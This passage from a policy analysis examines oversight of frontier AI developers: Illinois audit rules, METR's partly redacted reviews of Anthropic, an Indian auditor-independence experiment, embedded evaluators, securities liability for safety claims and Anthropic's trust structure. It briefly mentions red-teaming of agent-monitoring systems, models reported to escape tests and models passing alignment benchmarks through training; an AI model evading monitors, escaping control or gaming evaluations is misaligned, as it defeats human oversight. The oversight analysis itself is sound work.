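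The Act requires the auditor to review compliance, but not to judge whether the framework is strict enough, whether it is weaker than last year's, or whether the company should have released a particular model.

Suppose a framework requires outside testing before every release, and the developer changes the requirement to one test a year. It publishes the new version with a justification and carries out the one test. The auditor can find full compliance even if the company released five models without outside testing that year. Under the Act, the auditor's recommendations need only cover how the company can better ensure compliance, although nothing forbids an auditor from saying more.

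Even so, a compliance audit can settle questions that outsiders cannot. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have read OpenAI's internal tests of the model's autonomy and asked how the company had interpreted its framework before the launch. The auditor would still have had to decide what an ambiguous sentence in the framework meant.

Auditors who check compliance with the ban on misleading statements examine the risk more directly, because they must compare a company's public statements with what its staff believe. An outside evaluator made this kind of comparison at Anthropic in 2026.

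### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's safety work several times in 2026. No law required the reviews, and METR's access varied. In March, one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had also relied heavily on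 evidence it did not publish. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers part of the August report. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and it made no redactions.

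METR had much deeper access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

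Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received the chance to try the models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR said the access exceeded its expectations.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic also said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products.

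METR could read the private version, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a value of 1.97 from the private figures for one of the company's leading indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

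The public sentence was not plainly false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would probably have thought Anthropic was some way below the line, while the company considered it plausible that it had crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

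METR noticed this because it had both versions and enough data to recalculate the figure. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published a risk report on time would have missed it.

### The November estimate

METR published its own estimate on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

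| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, a company makes almost two years of its former progress in one year. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, a judgment it called substantially uncertain. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

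The interviews and internal data helped METR avoid some misleading numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for a training run.

Readers can check only part of the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how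 to move faster.

### What a redacted review can establish

Anthropic could not hide that it had withheld something, because METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that outsiders examined the internal evidence and that most of them thought progress had sped up considerably.

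Readers can be much less confident about the amount of acceleration. The published benchmark analysis is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old pace. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. A second opinion would be especially valuable here, but nobody can give one without access to the evidence. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

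METR was willing to question Anthropic's August wording, which is a reason to trust METR. But faster progress was partly good news for Anthropic, which was offering shares to investors that month.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If the evidence revealed how to develop models twice as fast, publishing it could help less careful developers catch up, which would harm safety as well as Anthropic. But a company with embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and the public could not tell the difference. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks earlier, Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk. In November the public got the conclusions and less than half of the best evidence. If a second evaluator or a public authority could read the unredacted version, they could check the conclusions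 without giving the information to competitors.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to hold Anthropic to account. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants.

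METR's critical findings in May and November count against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic decides whether to invite METR back. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but an evaluator that depends on a company for access has some of the same reasons to be lenient as one that depends on it for fees.

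In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists measured how much such dependence can distort an audit (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. They often paid less for an audit than proper measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors didn't take all of them.

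The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected half for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the real cost of the work.
3. Each reading had a 20% chance of a check, in which another agency visited the plant unannounced and measured the same pollutants.
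4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant did not pay them.

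The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The largest reductions came at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

| | Old system in Gujarat | New system in Gujarat | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer, but not according to the result |
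| Routine checks on the auditor's work | Very few | Repeat measurements | None in the Act |
| Limit on keeping the same auditor | Three years in a row | Not the plant's choice | None in the Act |

Illinois's system looks more like the one that failed in Gujarat, and it lacks some of the safeguards Gujarat had. Gujarat's auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports.

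The comparison has limits. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together and could not say how much each contributed, and they caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Large AI auditors may have more reputation to lose than small firms selling cheap pollution audits. But pollution has a numerical limit, and an inspector can measure it again. An auditor who wants to please a developer has more discretion when judging whether the developer "substantially complied" with rules the developer wrote.

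Illinois could still borrow parts of the design. Developers could pay into a fund, as they will for the state's administrative costs, and the state could assign auditors from an approved list. A second auditor could recheck a random fifth of the files. Because developers may forbid copying, the second auditor would usually have to work on the developer's premises too.

Honest audits alone might not produce the same results in Illinois as in Gujarat. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, while Illinois can seek penalties of at most $3 million per violation.

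### Standards that do not exist yet

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards, but nobody has settled equivalent ones for frontier model safety. Two competent auditors could use different methods on the same records and disagree about whether a deviation was material.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark because training taught it to pass that kind of test. Cotra still considers outside evaluators valuable but wants companies to publish more of their evidence,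 since experts cannot develop standards from private judgments.

This objection is strong against an auditor who certifies that a model is safe, but much weaker against one who checks whether a company ran a promised test, because that check depends more on records and interviews than on a science of AI risk.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues have proposed four "assurance levels" to show how thorough an audit was. The lowest is a time-limited review, while the highest involves continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Stating the level would help readers distinguish METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic from its review of a single internal document. Legislators or regulators would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

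Qualified auditors are also scarce. Anthropic named METR, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators in October, and was talking to several others. MultiState points out that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Developers compete for the same specialists and can usually pay them more.

Strict independence rules could shrink the pool further. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to models and free use of them, and a strict reading of Illinois's ban on financial interests might cover such gifts. Auditors also need excellent security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they obtained no sensitive information.

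### Evaluators inside the company

Yearly audits are slow for companies that can train and use a new model internally within months. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine how each company trains its models. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge by AI companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

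On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun doing this with METR. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

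Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the government and can rely on its legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR has already told the public things that Anthropic's own report left out, so Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. Still, the arrangement is voluntary, and it would be easiest to cancel when the evaluators found something serious.

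The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers could not dismiss the evaluators, and officials could act on their findings. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, reports that the bill would also let the government block dangerous models and would not override stronger state laws. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

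Government evaluators would need the same scarce specialists as private auditors, and the EU's AI Office already has too few staff for its work, according to the civil society report that Lawfare cited. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may also come to see its risks as the company does. Rotating them regularly would reduce this danger, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

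Developers may be more worried about politics. In the summer of 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models under criteria it never published, during a wider dispute with the company. Officials stationed at every developer would have even more information to use against a company they disliked. Congress could limit this risk by requiring published criteria, written reasons for any order and a quick appeal to a court. It could also require the evaluators to give their findings to both Congress and the administration, so that neither the company nor the president could hide them.

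## Anthropic's safety statements under securities law

Two weeks after METR published its redacted assessment, Anthropic sold shares to the public. It first had to file a registration statement, including the prospectus that investors receive, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A false safety claim in that statement can cost a company far more than a fine under SB 53, because the company may have to compensate investors for their losses.

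### Liability under Section 11

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if the company left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Anyone who bought the registered shares can sue, including people who bought them later on the stock exchange, unless they knew the truth when they bought. They don't normally have to show that they read the prospectus. But they must trace their shares to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing becomes much harder once employees and early investors sell unregistered shares on the same exchange.

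Buyers don't have to prove that the company lied or was careless. Congress made the company responsible even for honest mistakes because it knows the facts and receives the money. Directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares avoid liability if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement, a defence the company lacks. The banks, which in Anthropic's case include Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, therefore have their own reason to question a company's safety claims.

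All defendants can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the shares to fall. Including the banks' extra allotment, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed. Suppose the price fell to $63 after a safety claim turned out to be false, and Anthropic proved that $15 of the $20 drop came from a general fall in AI shares. If all the buyers still held their shares, it could owe

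1.127 billion × $5 = $5.6 billion,

or 5,600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. Class actions make such claims practical, because lawyers can sue for all the buyers at once and take their fee from the money recovered.

Investors still have to discover the false statement. In federal court, they usually cannot get internal documents until a judge refuses to dismiss the case. The SEC can investigate earlier, and it offers insiders a reward that SB 53 does not. If their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, they receive 10% to 30% of the money collected.

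### Facts, forecasts and praise

False claims about what a product does today are the easiest to punish. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice ordering for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that its AI eliminated the need for human order-taking, when most orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and poor finances among its reasons. Three months later it sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million from investors. The SEC alleged that contract workers were completing purchases that Saniger attributed to AI. Both cases concerned capabilities, but a specific claim about safety testing is just as easy to check.

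Forecasts are harder to challenge. A 1995 law protects listed companies that add meaningful warnings from private suits over many forward-looking statements. Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which investors have no earlier public reports to judge a company by. Anthropic therefore could not rely on that protection in its prospectus. It could still rely on an older judge-made rule that specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading.

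Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" would normally assume that the company had asked a lawyer.

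Courts usually dismiss securities claims based on a company's vague self-praise or general ideals. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, which its chief executive had violated, because the code expressed aspirations.

Published safety figures can change the outcome of a securities case. Massey Energy told investors that safety came first and published accident rates that compared well with the mining industry's. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, shareholders alleged that the rates were false. The judge let the case proceed under a provision that requires proof of intent or recklessness, and it settled for $265 million.

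### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's original *Form S-1 Registration Statement* of October 26 contained more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Huxiu's Chinese summary, *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), counts nine risk items on safety, six of them about AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The company also disclosed an FTC inquiry and said that its models had escaped from tests (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*).

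Anthropic said it manages these risks through its Responsible Scaling Policy and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". It had already called the policy a "voluntary framework" in February, when it dropped its promise to pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow development on its own.

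Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound more like a normal company. If so, the omission could also matter legally, because a company that expects to give up large revenues for safety has to tell the people buying its shares. It should also avoid implying that it will give up revenue if it doesn't expect to.

### The threshold statement of November 10

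Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, which Anthropic need only "observe or expect". AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

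Anthropic described its position differently in successive versions of the filing. On October 26 it warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it occurred. On November 2 it admitted that this had already happened. It added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On November 10 it dropped the sentence about current models and announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on its current models.

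The changes made the filing more accurate. A warning that something "may" happen can mislead investors if it has already happened, as a federal appeals court held in 2021 in a case about a data leak at Google's parent company. The sentence about current models could also have misled readers, because the second route to the threshold depends on the pace of progress across models. Section 11 applies to the text in force when the registration takes effect, on November 18 according to Anthropic (2026), so the company had good reason to correct its draft before then. METR's findings, published on November 5, may also have influenced the last change.

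The statement did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much faster it expected them to make research, or when. Anthropic had redacted its forecasts, along with other evidence, from METR's assessment. The day before the amendment, it had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold. Zinner points out that this is consistent with the filing, because the report covers one model and the filing covers the company's expectations.

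Meeting the threshold triggers a set of plans but not a pause. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Its risk reports must describe progress on these plans. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

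*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the November 2 amendment, says Anthropic has no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that becomes possible. The company was also considering a change to the policy to preserve human control, so it may still add a rule.

An investor could not use Section 11 to make Anthropic carry out any of this, because the law only provides damages for a misleading document. If Anthropic had told investors that it already recorded all critical work when it did not, they could have had a claim. The threshold statement is mostly an opinion, so under *Omnicare* an investor would have to show that Anthropic did not believe it or concealed something important about its basis, such as the fact that most of its own analysts had rejected the forecast behind it. The investor would also need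 to have suffered a loss, which may be unlikely because many shareholders would welcome a doubling in the pace of research.

### A safeguard that the company may drop

Securities law protects people from buying shares on false information, so a company can comply by describing a weak safeguard accurately. Suppose a developer writes in its prospectus that it tests every model for eight weeks but may shorten or end the tests at any time. If it later cuts them to one week, investors have no claim, because they knew it could. But if management had already decided on the cut when the registration took effect, the word "may" would be misleading.

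A false promise might go unpunished if investors lose nothing by it, as when skipping the tests brings in revenue and the share price rises. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Its shareholders may therefore gain from the acceleration that the safety threshold concerns, at least until something goes wrong. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) calls for AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public, objecting that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else.

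Disclosure to investors can still help the public. Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone following the company's safety work had to learn of it from the share prospectus. Regulators and critics can use that admission even if they own no shares.

Section 11 applies only to Anthropic's statements in this offering, and claims under it expire after three years at the latest. For ordinary annual reports and blog posts, investors must generally prove intent or recklessness, and the company can use a legal protection for forecasts that was unavailable to it in November. The SEC does not check safety claims itself, and Anthropic had to state on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator had judged whether the prospectus was accurate.

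### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also tries to bind itself through its ownership. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, the trustees' chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

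The seven co-founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic told ordinary shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. This makes it equally hard for investors to force the company to put profit first and to insist on a safeguard.

The trust's power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lets the trustees choose directors and give advice but denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. If the board weakened the safety policy against their advice, the trustees could replace the directors only afterwards. Before the offering, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

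Critics have long doubted that the trust could resist determined shareholders. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, under terms that outsiders could not read. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by two lawyers and a law professor who had worked on the trust, explained that doing so would take a supermajority, which would grow over time. The share offering ended some of the secrecy, because Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as public exhibits (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026).

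Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the trust is well protected from outside investors but much less protected from the people it supervises. Employees might refuse to help the founders weaken it, and some joined Anthropic because of its safety mission. But employees also own shares, and a conflict serious enough to threaten the trust's authority could involve a lot of money.

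Outsiders cannot enforce the company's mission either. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to the people its conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the competing interests, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could easily own. A court would still uphold the directors' decision if it was informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. California's attorney general can enforce the commitments OpenAI made in 2025, but Anthropic does not appear to have a similar agreement with any state.
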